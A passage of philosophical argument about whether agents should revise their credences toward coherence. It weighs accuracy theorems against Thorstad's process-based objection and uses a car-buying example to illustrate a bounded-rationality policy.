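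The accuracy theorems seem to favour revising towards coherence, since they show that an incoherent agent can always do so in a way that makes its credences more accurate whatever happens. Thorstad accepts the theorems but points out that they compare finished sets of credences and ignore the thinking that produced them. A method that reliably yields coherent credences may yield quite different ones from those the theorems show to be more accurate, and these may be further from the truth.

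People who see coherence as an ideal to approach can accept this too. De Bona and Staffel say they are trying to identify good updates, whatever process leads to them, much as other decision theorists specify which conclusions to reach but not how. On this view, a quick and slightly incoherent method may be the best available to a limited agent even though its results fall short of the ideal. Thorstad replies that the ideal then loses much of its authority, because an agent may deserve no criticism, and perhaps even praise, for falling short of it. Defenders could instead count coherence as one good among several, but they would have to explain how much accuracy it is worth. Insisting on coherence however much accuracy is lost seems the least promising position, since it is hard to see why anyone should prefer coherent judgements to true ones.

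The first of these replies seems sound if the aim is to measure how far an agent falls short, but it doesn't help the agent decide how much effort to make. A sensible policy is to use whichever quick method tends to be accurate, then repair its results when the agent notices a conflict and the repair is likely to be worth the effort, as in Good's account of when information is worth having. If the car buyer only ever sees two of the cars at a time, she may never have a reason to reconsider her rule. But if all three are on the same lot, her rule first excludes A, because it costs over $1,000 more than C, and then picks B over C for safety. She buys B, although she would have chosen A if C hadn't been there. If each safety star is worth $600 to her, a minute spent weighing price against safety would have been worth $500.
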